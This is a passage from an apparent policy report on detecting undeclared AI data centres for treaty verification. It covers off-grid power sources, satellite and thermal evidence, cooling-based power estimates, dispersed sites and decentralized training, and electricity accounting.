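Fuel cells, geothermal plants and hydropower plants can also generate electricity without combustion. Data-centre developers ordered gigawatts of fuel cells in 2026, but almost all of these cells will run on natural gas and emit carbon dioxide. Hydrogen fuel cells would emit only water, though making and storing the hydrogen takes a lot of extra equipment. Geothermal and hydropower plants need no fuel, but they only work at sites with suitable geology or a suitable river.

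### Electricity from gas without a flame

A solid-oxide fuel cell is a thin ceramic plate with air on one side and fuel on the other, at roughly 700 to 850°C. Natural gas is mostly methane, which first reacts with steam to give hydrogen:

CH₄ + 2 H₂O → CO₂ + 4 H₂

On the air side, oxygen picks up electrons and becomes oxide ions, which can travel through the hot ceramic:

½ O₂ + 2e⁻ → O²⁻

On the fuel side, the ions combine with the hydrogen to make water and release the electrons:

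H₂ + O²⁻ → H₂O + 2e⁻

The electrons can't pass through the ceramic, so they flow back to the air side through a wire as an electric current.

The steps add up to CH₄ + 2 O₂ → CO₂ + 2 H₂O, which is also the equation for burning methane. A cubic metre of gas therefore produces as much carbon dioxide in a fuel cell as in an engine, but the fuel cell gets more electricity out of it. At an efficiency of 54 per cent, typical for new cells, a gigawatt takes

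1 ÷ 0.54 = 1.85 GW

of gas, or about 4.4 million cubic metres a day. The carbon dioxide comes to about 9,000 tonnes a day, a quarter less than from small turbines and engines. The waste heat falls from 1.5 GW to about 0.85 GW.

Fuel cells emit almost no nitrogen oxides, because these form when a flame makes air hot enough for its nitrogen and oxygen to combine. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, report that Project Jupiter, the Oracle campus in New Mexico, dropped gas turbines in favour of fuel cells in April 2026. The new design's 2.45 GW of cells would emit about 34 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, or 4 kg an hour. Gas generators with exhaust controls would emit about 2,100 tonnes for the same output, at the analysts' rate of 0.10 grams per kilowatt-hour.

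In good conditions, satellites that map nitrogen dioxide can detect a single source that emits roughly 100 kg an hour or more, so they might detect the gas generators but not the fuel cells. Carbon dioxide is harder to detect from orbit because the air already contains so much of it, and 9,000 tonnes a day from one site is near the limit of what current instruments can detect.

Project Jupiter's gas pipeline was due in August 2026, but Holbrook and colleagues now expect the first gas in April or May 2027. The project also needs an air permit, and in August the state's Supreme Court halted the permitting process. Texas is quicker, and approved a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a fee of $900. That approval left a public record but did not prove that anyone had bought the cells.

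Linear generators also avoid a flame, but without electrochemistry. They compress fuel and air until the mixture reacts throughout the chamber at a fairly low temperature, which drives magnets back and forth through copper coils. The Californian company Mainspring makes them, and the utility American Electric Power (AEP) has agreed to buy up to 1.6 GW over eight years, according to Howland (2026), *AEP in deal to buy up to 1.6 GW of Mainspring linear*. When they run on natural gas, they too emit carbon dioxide and need a pipeline.

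### The orders of 2026

Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of binding fuel-cell orders for AI sites at Bloom Energy, a Californian company, and only 0.03 GW at its nearest rival. Anyone with access to Bloom's order book would therefore know about almost every large fuel-cell plant for AI in this count.

The largest announced deal is Oracle's. Silicon Valley Daily's *Bloom Energy Soars on Oracle Partnership* (2026) reports that Oracle intends to buy up to 2.8 GW and has contracted for 1.2 GW. Project Jupiter may account for much of this, so adding its 2.45 GW to the total could count the same capacity twice. In November NTT DATA, a Japanese technology company, announced 900 MW for several data centres around the world.

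| Customer | Fuel cells, MW | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle, several American sites | up to 2,800 | 1,200 MW under contract in April 2026 |
| NTT DATA, several sites worldwide | 900 | First shipments in 2027 |
| Google, Wyoming | 702 | Full operation due by the end of 2028 |
| Nebius, first American site with its own power | 328 | Ten-year power agreement |

AEP plans a 702 MW fuel cell plant, which it will own, for Google's site near Cheyenne, Wyoming. The Vanguard USA's *AEP plans $4B, 702-MW Bloom fuel cell plant for Google* reports that AEP's 14 October announcement names Google as the buyer under a 20-year contract. Holbrook and colleagues give the capacity as 900 MW, which matches the limit in the plant's air permit.

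The records for this plant appeared over more than a year. According to Cleanview, a company applied to Wyoming's environment regulator in September 2025 for up to 900 MW of fuel cells at a site that its developer had already announced as an AI campus. In January 2026 AEP told investors that it was buying about $2.65 billion of fuel cells for an unnamed customer near Cheyenne. Measured AI, a newsletter on data-centre infrastructure, found Google's name in a site plan filed with the county on 30 June. Outsiders knew the plant's location, maximum size and purpose about nine months before the customer's name appeared in a public filing.

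According to the same records, the fuel cells occupy three yards totalling 86.8 acres (0.35 square kilometres), or half a square kilometre per gigawatt at 702 MW. In a satellite image, the rows of cabinets could be mistaken for batteries. The gas line is more distinctive. It is 7.2 miles long and 36 inches wide, and it will also feed 1.15 GW of gas turbines next door. The local utility will buy all the fuel cells' output and resell it to Google, so the campus will not be off-grid.

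Fuel cells are also quick to install and fairly easy to move. Bloom had one system for Oracle working in 55 days, enough time for only about 11 passes by the Sentinel-2 satellites, whose images are free. AEP's finance chief said that if the Cheyenne site fell through, Google could put the cells at another site, which "could be anywhere in the U.S." A purchase record for fuel cells is therefore weaker evidence of a location than one for a dam or a large turbine.

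Large off-grid fuel-cell plants will also need supercapacitors, which few people have ordered before. Fuel cells raise their output too slowly for the sudden jumps in demand from AI training, so Bloom pairs them with supercapacitors, which store little energy but release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Project Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the existing precedent is 58 MW.

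AEP plans to add carbon capture to the fuel-cell plant in Wyoming, which would remove most of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust. At full output the plant would produce about 2.3 million tonnes of the gas a year. Capture is easier with fuel cells because the spent fuel leaves as carbon dioxide and steam, with little nitrogen mixed in. The site would still need compressors, a pipeline and deep wells to dispose of the captured gas.

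### Hydrogen for the dark weeks

A fuel cell that runs on hydrogen emits only water, but the power is carbon-free only if the hydrogen is "green", meaning made with renewable electricity (Fortune, 2025). A gigawatt of fuel cells would use about 1,300 tonnes of hydrogen a day. A road trailer carries about a tonne of compressed hydrogen, so an off-grid site of that size would have to make its own or have a pipeline.

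Hydrogen is more useful as a way to store solar power. A preprint, *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025), proposes a 1 GW data centre with solar panels, batteries for the night and hydrogen stored in salt caverns for the winter. In good weather, surplus solar power runs electrolysers, which split water into hydrogen and oxygen. In dark weeks, fuel cells turn the hydrogen back into electricity.

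The preprint's estimated saving is $1.1 billion a year compared with solar and batteries alone. Over 8,760 GWh, that is about $0.126 per kilowatt-hour, twice the earlier estimate of the Abu Dhabi project's entire cost before upkeep. The solar-and-battery plant in the comparison must therefore be very expensive, presumably because it has to meet full demand through the worst winter weeks. An operator who could stop training for a few days a year would save much less by adding hydrogen. The paper had not been peer reviewed when it appeared.

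A rough calculation shows how much equipment this adds. Suppose the hydrogen must carry the full load for ten days, or 240 GWh. A kilogram of hydrogen contains 33.3 kWh, and a fuel cell might turn 55 per cent of it into electricity, so the site must store

240,000,000 ÷ (0.55 × 33.3) = 13.1 million kg

or about 13,100 tonnes. Batteries for the same ten days would have to hold about 266 GWh, as much as 14 Abu Dhabi batteries.

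Electrolysers use about 52 kWh for each kilogram of hydrogen, so filling the store takes 680 GWh, of which only 35 per cent reaches the computers. Filling it in six months, running eight hours a day, would take about 470 MW of electrolysers. The world had only a few gigawatts of them in the mid-2020s, so outside China an order of that size would attract attention. The panels are less of a problem, because a field the size of Abu Dhabi's, when new, produces on average about 4 GWh a day more than a constant gigawatt load needs, just enough to fill the store in six months. The site would also need a full gigawatt of fuel cells, because they have to supply the whole load once the batteries are empty.

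A large salt cavern can supply about 4,000 tonnes of hydrogen before its pressure drops too low, so the site needs four. To make one, engineers drill into thick salt, pump in fresh water and draw out brine, which usually takes two or three years. A cavern of 500,000 cubic metres produces about 4 million cubic metres of brine, which must go through a pipeline to the sea, down deep disposal wells or into large evaporation ponds. The ponds are bright and easy to see from orbit, but once the cavern is finished, little remains on the surface except wellheads and compressors.

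Thick salt lies under parts of Texas, Utah, northern Germany and the Middle East, among other places. Where there is none, the hydrogen would have to go into tanks. NASA's largest sphere for liquid hydrogen holds about 330 tonnes, so the ten-day reserve would fill 40 spheres of that size.

### Heat from deep rock

A geothermal plant brings hot water or steam up from deep wells, uses the heat to drive a turbine and usually pumps the water back down. The rock stays hot day and night and in every season, so a good plant can run for 90 per cent of the year or more. Supplying a gigawatt would take about 1.1 GW of generating capacity, plus a few spare units and only enough batteries to absorb jumps in load.

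Temperature limits where this works. Rock gets hotter by about 30°C with each kilometre of depth in most places. If the surface is at 15°C, reaching 200°C takes a well of

(200 − 15) ÷ 30 = 6.2 km

which is deep and expensive. Near volcanoes, or where the Earth's crust is thin, drillers can reach the same temperature in less than 3 km. Conventional plants also need rock with natural cracks full of water, which is why they cluster in countries such as Iceland, Kenya and Indonesia. Enhanced geothermal systems need only the heat, because engineers open cracks by pumping in water at high pressure.

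The largest enhanced geothermal project is Fervo Energy's Cape Station in Utah. The company planned to deliver the first 100 MW in 2026 and reach 500 MW in 2028, so two plants like it at full size would supply a gigawatt. The largest conventional geothermal field, the Geysers in California, produces less than a gigawatt from more than 300 steam wells after six decades of development.

Construction would be the best time to look. Fervo's tests suggest about 10 MW from each production well, so a gigawatt would need at least 100, and perhaps as many again to return the water. If each took three weeks, ten drilling rigs would need

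200 × 3 ÷ 10 = 60 weeks

to finish them. A rig is as tall as a 15-storey building and carries lights at night. Opening the cracks takes ponds of water and rows of pump trucks, and causes small earthquakes that distant seismometers may pick up. In an oil region such as west Texas, ten more rigs would look ordinary. In an area without oil or gas, geologists would wonder what the drillers were after.

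The finished plant would give off about 7 GW of waste heat for each gigawatt of electricity, more than three times as much as the microreactor fleet, and would need correspondingly large coolers. Water at 200°C drives a turbine much less efficiently than a flame does, and such plants turn perhaps 12 per cent of the heat into electricity. Radar satellites can also measure the ground sinking by millimetres a year if the operator takes out more water than it puts back.

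### Rivers and reservoirs

A hydropower plant generates electricity from falling water. The flow it needs, in cubic metres per second, is

Q = P ÷ (9,810 × H × 0.9)

where P is the power in watts, H the height of the drop in metres, 9,810 the weight of a cubic metre of water in newtons and 0.9 the efficiency of the machinery. For a gigawatt, a 100-metre drop takes about 1,130 cubic metres a second, half the average flow of the Rhine near the sea. A 600-metre drop takes only 190. Few countries have an unused river with that much water or such a long drop.

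A reservoir stores water in the wet season and releases it in the dry season, so a hydropower plant can keep its output constant for months. Without a reservoir, the plant's output varies with the river's flow. Even large reservoirs run low in long droughts, as in 2024, when low water at the Kariba Dam led to long power cuts in Zambia.

Iceland's 690 MW Kárahnjúkar hydropower plant was built for a single large customer, an aluminium smelter belonging to the American company Alcoa. It averages about 525 MW, so two such plants would run a gigawatt data centre. Its main reservoir covers 57 square kilometres, and two would flood about as much land as a solar field for the same load occupies. Reservoirs in flatter country need far more land for the same power. The Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam floods up to 1,900 square kilometres for an expected average of less than 2 GW.

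Nobody could build such a dam unnoticed. Engineers have to move millions of cubic metres of rock or concrete, and anyone living in the valley has to leave. The Ethiopian dam took 14 years to build, and Egypt, which depends on the same river, followed its filling closely.

An existing dam is a better option for a government that wants to hide its purpose, because the only large things the government would have to build are the data centre and a short power line. A closed smelter may already have the buildings and the power connection. In Massena, New York, cryptocurrency miners moved into a former Alcoa smelter that had run on hydropower.

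Diverting a gigawatt from an existing dam would leave a gap in the public power supply, unless a smelter or other large customer had closed. A neighbour downstream could estimate the dam's output by measuring the river's flow and putting it into the formula above with the height of the drop. If the dam seemed to generate far more power than the country reported using, an inspectorate could ask where the rest went. The estimate would be too high if some of the water bypassed the turbines, but large releases over a spillway show up as white water in satellite images.

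## From power plant to data centre: heat, cooling and dispersed sites

Replacing gas engines with solar panels, wind turbines or reactors does not change how much heat the computers produce. The chips, pumps, fans and power supplies still turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. A site that draws a gigawatt therefore has to release about a gigawatt of heat, day and night, on top of any heat from the power plant.

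In most new AI data centres, a liquid flows past the chips and carries their heat outdoors. An air-cooled system then blows air over the warm pipes. If the air warms by 20 degrees, a gigawatt takes about 42,000 cubic metres of it a second. A cooling tower instead lets some of the water evaporate, and each kilogram that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules. A gigawatt would need

1,000 ÷ 2.4 = 417 kg of water per second

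or 36,000 tonnes a day. Few deserts have that much water to spare, so the operator of a large solar-powered site would probably choose air cooling, which takes more fans. Either way the equipment stands outdoors. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out, it is hard to hide the huge chillers that keep billions of dollars' worth of computers from overheating.

### Estimating power from fans

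Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI expects a substation even at sites with their own generators, because nearly all such sites eventually connect to the grid. An off-grid site might have no grid substation, and a solar site with large batteries might have few generators or none. The cooling units are therefore the most dependable of the three features for identifying off-grid sites.

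To estimate power, Epoch AI's analysts identify the type of cooling, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter or the unit's floor area. They compared these features with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to find out how much heat a unit of a given size can remove. Two formulas then give the power of the computers (IT power) and of the whole site:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

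total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead includes an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total power divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They modelled the total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, and calculating it from the water flow in a permit gives almost the same figure. If the overhead factor is 1.1, the computers could draw about 190 MW and the whole building about 230 MW. Each tower removes about 30 MW of heat, so removing a gigawatt would take about 33 such towers, with 66 fans.

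The match in Omaha was unusually good. Epoch AI warns that a unit's true capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Errors have been smaller in practice. Where the analysts had another estimate for comparison, the model's figure was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, and they think 80 per cent of their IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. But they tuned the model on the same reference data, so these comparisons are not an independent test.

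An estimate of a site's power can be off by a factor of two and still be useful in a search for undeclared computing. A gigawatt site might be estimated at 500 MW or 2 GW, and either figure would justify a closer look. If a government declares a 700 MW site and an inspector suspects that it draws a gigawatt, the inspector needs a much more accurate estimate.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause worse errors. Epoch AI first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which led to a model estimate of 1.5 GW, unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious outdoor fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

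Epoch AI also says it may miss many data centres under 100 MW, which could add up to a lot of computing. According to its *AI data centers*, coverage grew from 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing in November 2025 to 86 sites with 44 per cent in September 2026. The November 2026 estimate is 45 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. One of the newer entries is a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, so the method can work in China too.

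These numbers are a poor guide to how well a determined inspectorate would do. Epoch AI starts mostly from news, company announcements and existing databases, which would not mention a secret site. But it also has a small budget and usually covers only the largest data centres. Its analysts have also found sites from very little information. For example, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they looked for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

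### What photographs reveal during construction

The Federation of American Scientists tested satellite photographs on two known data centres. The first was a 100 MW project by the Gulf company Khazna in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. An image from 14 October 2024 showed disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, and Khazna announced the next day that it had broken ground. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but images from that month and from May showed workers still laying the foundations. The steel was not close to complete until August. Khazna had promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed the first phase to December 2026.

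In the second case, Colossus 1 in Memphis, the analyst estimated the power supply from the site's substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. A third looked about as large as the second, so the analyst assumed another 150 MW, which the utility's figures confirmed. Epoch AI's cooling method gave a much wider range for the same site, 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

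Both cases began with a known address. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite photographs better for following construction than for finding data centres, because a finished hall can look like any other large building and changes little from month to month. More is visible during construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can even show how many rows of computers the builders have planned for.

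This favours an analyst who already suspects a particular site. A gigawatt solar field would lead the analyst to such a site, and free archived images could then show what was built nearby and when.

### What thermal satellites can add

A photograph shows that a site has cooling units, and a thermal camera can help show whether they are running. The British company SatVu launched its HotSat-2 satellite on 30 March 2026, with pixels as small as 3.5 metres. The European Space Agency gives the same figure for the camera on the earlier HotSat-1. A fan like those in Omaha would cover about two pixels of that size, whereas a single thermal pixel from the Landsat satellites would cover a whole row of cooling towers.

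In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), a sales article for investors, SatVu claims its thermal images can show when a data centre starts up, often days or weeks before an announcement, and which substations and chillers are under load. Its example is a picture of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the HotSat-1 satellite took that picture before its camera failed in 2023.

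The claims are plausible because working transformers and chillers get warm, but one picture of a known site does not show that SatVu could find an unknown one. The new satellite's first pictures were of two refineries and a gas-export plant, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). Thick cloud blocks infrared, although the company says its monitoring works in any weather.

A thermal image also would not distinguish AI chips from bitcoin machines, because both turn electricity into heat. It would miss the heat that leaves as warm air, so an analyst would still need the fan count to estimate the load.

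Each image covers 16 square kilometres, so it would take more than 130,000 images to cover Saudi Arabia. The satellite is therefore better suited to checking a few suspicious places than to searching a country. It began commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026).

### From a plant to its customer

Suppose an analyst has found a large solar field with no known buyer for its electricity. The power has to leave the field by cable, and the voltage limits how far it can reasonably go. A three-phase circuit carries

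P = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage and I the current. At 34.5 kilovolts and 600 amps this comes to 36 MW, so a gigawatt would need 28 circuits. Laying 28 circuits across a campus is ordinary work. Laying them for 50 kilometres would mean a wide and expensive strip of trenches. At 400 kilovolts and 1,500 amps a single circuit is enough, but it normally needs tall pylons or a costly buried cable, and a high-voltage substation at each end.

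The data centre is therefore probably inside the solar field or close to its edge. A square field of 90 square kilometres is 9.5 kilometres on each side, and the field plus a 5-kilometre strip around it covers about 360 square kilometres. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that commercial satellite images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging the whole area once could cost as little as $5,400.

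The analyst would then look for the buildings. The Ajman project has a footprint of 100,000 square metres for 100 MW of computers. At that density, a gigawatt would take up one square kilometre. For a denser design, Koopmanschap and Barten allow 2,000 square metres for 10 MW, or a fifth of a square kilometre per gigawatt.

Road traffic helps to rule out other large customers. An aluminium smelter is the most obvious alternative in the Gulf, where Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists smelters of 1.2 and 1.6 GW. Smelting takes about 14 MWh per tonne, so a constant gigawatt makes

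8,760,000 ÷ 14 = 626,000 tonnes

of aluminium a year. It also takes about twice that weight of alumina, the refined ore. At 30 tonnes a truck, the two add up to about 170 loads a day, unless the smelter has its own port or railway. A finished data centre receives hardly any bulk freight. A bitcoin mine doesn't either, so traffic cannot settle what the processors are doing.

Timing can also help show which power plant supplies which data halls. Because idle chips are so expensive, the owner has a strong reason to finish both together. If the cooling units appear in the same months as the last blocks of solar panels, they probably belong to the same project.

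Epoch AI has already used evidence from a power plant to estimate how many chips were running at a data centre, Colossus 2. Its analysts saw that the gas turbines in Mississippi looked connected, with little construction left around them. They concluded from the turbines and earlier posts by Elon Musk that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running, as quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The turbines alone would have shown only how much power was available.

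American intelligence faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when enriching uranium took huge amounts of electricity. Lowenhaupt, in *The Decryption of a Picture*, describes how a Soviet magazine's photograph of a grid control room helped the CIA work out the power supply to secret atomic plants in the Urals. *Mission to Birch Woods*, another CIA account, says analysts expected pictures from the U-2 spy plane to reveal a plant's use of electricity and cooling water, but specialists took months to interpret them because Soviet engineers had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. A Chinese data centre with an unfamiliar cooling system could delay analysts in the same way.

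### Ten sites or a hundred

An operator could divide a gigawatt of computing among several smaller sites. Each would need less land and fewer chips, though the totals would stay the same.

| | One site | Ten sites | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at each | 1 GW | 100 MW | 10 MW |
| H100s at each | 770,000 | 77,000 | 7,700 |
| Solar field at each, km² | 90–150 | 9–15 | 0.9–1.5 |
| Pixels of 10 m in each field | 900,000–1,500,000 | 90,000–150,000 | 9,000–15,000 |
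| Storage at each, GWh | 19–21 | 1.9–2.1 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Existing solar parks of at least this size, rough estimate | 18 | 310 | 2,800 |

The last row extends the earlier power-law estimate to parks of 520 and 52 MW. Even the smallest field is about a hundred times the minimum size that Robinson and colleagues look for, so satellite surveys would probably map most of the hundred fields. But smaller parks look more ordinary, and nobody would examine a 60 MW solar park just because of its size.

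Smaller data centres are also harder to recognise, but a building that holds 10 MW of computers still has an unusually large cooling plant for its floor area. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey that found cooling towers at 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres but only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building would be odd. Below about 5 MW, the operator can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, so the cooling equipment no longer distinguishes the data centre from other buildings.

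Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that most 10 MW sites are detectable if nobody is hiding them. With concealment, they cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes each of the ten 100 MW sites. Their 10 MW threshold comes from Clymer's classifier. The four data centres it missed were all 3.2 MW or smaller, so his test provides little evidence about sites just below 10 MW.

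Off-grid power makes a small site more conspicuous. A 10 MW data centre that draws on the grid in an industrial district looks like many other buildings. If it runs on its own solar panels, it needs a solar field at least 450 times as large as the building, and most industrial districts don't have the room. Wind power would take about eight turbines, not counting any reserve for calm weather. The turbines would look ordinary, but a private cable from them to a windowless building would be unusual.

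Dispersal also gives the observer more chances. If each of n sites independently has a probability q of arousing suspicion, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose a single gigawatt site has a 90 per cent chance of being noticed. If sites are noticed independently of one another, using ten sites instead lowers the chance that at least one is noticed only if the chance at each is below 21 per cent. With a hundred sites, the chance at each must be below 2.3 per cent.

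The chances of detecting each site would not be independent, however. An analyst who mistakes one site for a farm building may make the same mistake at the other 99. But once somebody identifies one correctly, the rest become easier to find, as the Amazon buildings in Mississippi did. The same builders and suppliers would probably work on many of the sites. Baker and colleagues suggest examining the suppliers' public statements and private documents, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips.

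More sites also need more staff. Filling one post around the clock takes about five employees, so if even the smallest site needs ten people on duty, including guards, a hundred sites need 5,000 staff. Each site leaves fewer job advertisements and permits than a large campus would, but any of the 5,000 staff could tell outsiders about the project.

Finding one site in a hundred would prove that a government had broken a treaty, but shutting it down would remove only 1 per cent of the computing. To stop a training run, inspectors have to find most of the sites before the run ends. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips, whose total number stays the same when the operator spreads them across more sites.

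### Training across separate sites

Dispersed sites are useful for a single training run only if they can work together. The simplest method is data parallelism. Each site keeps a copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The sites then average their adjustments before the next step.

Epoch AI designed a 10 GW training run of this kind, using 23 sites beside American gas plants with spare capacity. A fibre network 4,800 kilometres long would connect them, and the run would train a model with 72 trillion parameters. Light needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so distance is not the main difficulty. The sites have to exchange an enormous amount of data every five seconds. With 16 bits per parameter and at most 5 per cent of the time for exchanges, each link needs a capacity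 of

B = 16 × N ÷ (0.05 × H × t)

bits per second, where N is the number of parameters, t the length of a step in seconds and H the number of steps between exchanges. For this run, with an exchange at every step, it comes to 4.6 million gigabits per second. Epoch AI plans for 6 million, which leaves some margin for delays.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. In the worst case, splitting the training across sites would add five days to a 100-day run. Companies have already done parts of this. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because a dispersed run has more links that can fail and needs permits and skilled workers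 in many places.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each data centre used in dispersed training would still be too big to keep secret, and that connecting smaller ones would take so much fibre that outsiders could easily track the construction. The fibre argument depends on how often the sites exchange data.

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) lets each site take many training steps alone before it shares its changes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this reduces the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of H, the number of steps between exchanges. For a model with two trillion parameters and five-second steps, the formula gives 128,000 gigabits per second if the sites exchange data at every step, which would take three pairs of the fibres in Epoch AI's design. If they exchange data every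 hundred steps, the requirement falls to 1,280 gigabits per second, or two of the 64 channels on one pair. An operator might be able to rent that capacity from a telephone company, and a remote site would then need only a short new cable to the nearest main line.

The same paper notes that fewer exchanges make it harder to combine the sites' work well and can produce a worse model. Newer versions seem to reduce this problem. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) presents one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a test of it across four American regions. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, yet the model did as well on standard tests as one trained in a single data centre. It had 12 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of the two trillion in the example, so the result does not show that a frontier model would train equally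 well across a hundred sites.

In that version, a site that fails loses only its own recent work, and the others continue. This suits solar power, because a site under a week of cloud could shut down while the rest carried on. The operator might then install fewer batteries at each site, which would make the battery yard a weaker clue.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that training on ordinary people's computers over the public internet is growing about twentyfold a year. It forecasts that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing to match the leading companies this decade. That forecast offers little reassurance about a government that already owns ten data centres.

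A verifier therefore shouldn't count on finding new trenches. Telephone companies' records could show regular bursts of traffic between the same buildings, but an inspectorate would need the companies' cooperation or an intelligence service's help to see those records. A government could also avoid the telephone companies by using its own military network.

### Electricity missing from the grid

Undeclared computing could also run on an existing power plant that everyone knows about. The operator then builds no new solar field or reactor. Instead, the grid receives less electricity than the plant generates:

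missing = output − plant's own use − metered deliveries

A constant gigawatt is less than 0.1 per cent of China's electricity and about 0.2 per cent of America's, far less than either country loses in its power lines. Neither country's national total is accurate enough to reveal it. It would be roughly 5 per cent of the United Arab Emirates' electricity and more than 40 per cent of Iceland's, where it would be obvious.

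Checking individual plants works better than assessing a whole region. In a 1961 report, CIA analysts added up the power stations and substations visible in satellite photographs of the Urals and estimated a capacity of about 6,500 MW. The figure left out power arriving over a long-distance line from the Volga, so the analysts could not treat the region as a closed system. An inspectorate with access to the meters at each plant would not have that problem.

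An outsider without access has to estimate a plant's output from physical signs. The weather gives a fair estimate for a solar or wind farm. A nuclear plant usually releases its waste heat into a river or the sea. If warm water keeps flowing from a one-gigawatt reactor that supposedly delivers almost nothing to the grid, the electricity must be going elsewhere.

In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive claims that the company can track this kind of heat and tell whether a plant's generators are working, citing its images of Yongbyon in North Korea. This is a vendor's claim, and it covers only whether a plant is on or off. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that thermal detection is unlikely to work for underwater data centres, except for running ones in very shallow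 or calm water.

This check fails if nobody was using the electricity before. One gas plant in Epoch AI's design, in Maryland, produces only 2 per cent of what it could in a year. If a data centre used the rest, the grid's supply would not fall, though the plant would burn far more gas. A wind farm or dam with surplus output burns no fuel, so an analyst would have to notice that turbines which used to stand still on windy days were now turning, or that less water was going over the spillway.

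A government may also declare a false customer for the power. Inspectors can then compare the electricity supplied with the customer's output. If a smelter supposedly uses a gigawatt but ships only 313,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, 500 MW is unaccounted for.

If the declared customer is a data centre, inspectors have to go inside. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its declared design. At a data centre, the same check could reveal hidden rooms with undeclared chips. Electricity meters could support it. At the rate Scher and Thiergart give, 500,000 declared H100s should draw about 650 MW. If the meters showed a steady 1,000 MW, inspectors would need to find out what was using the other 350 MW.
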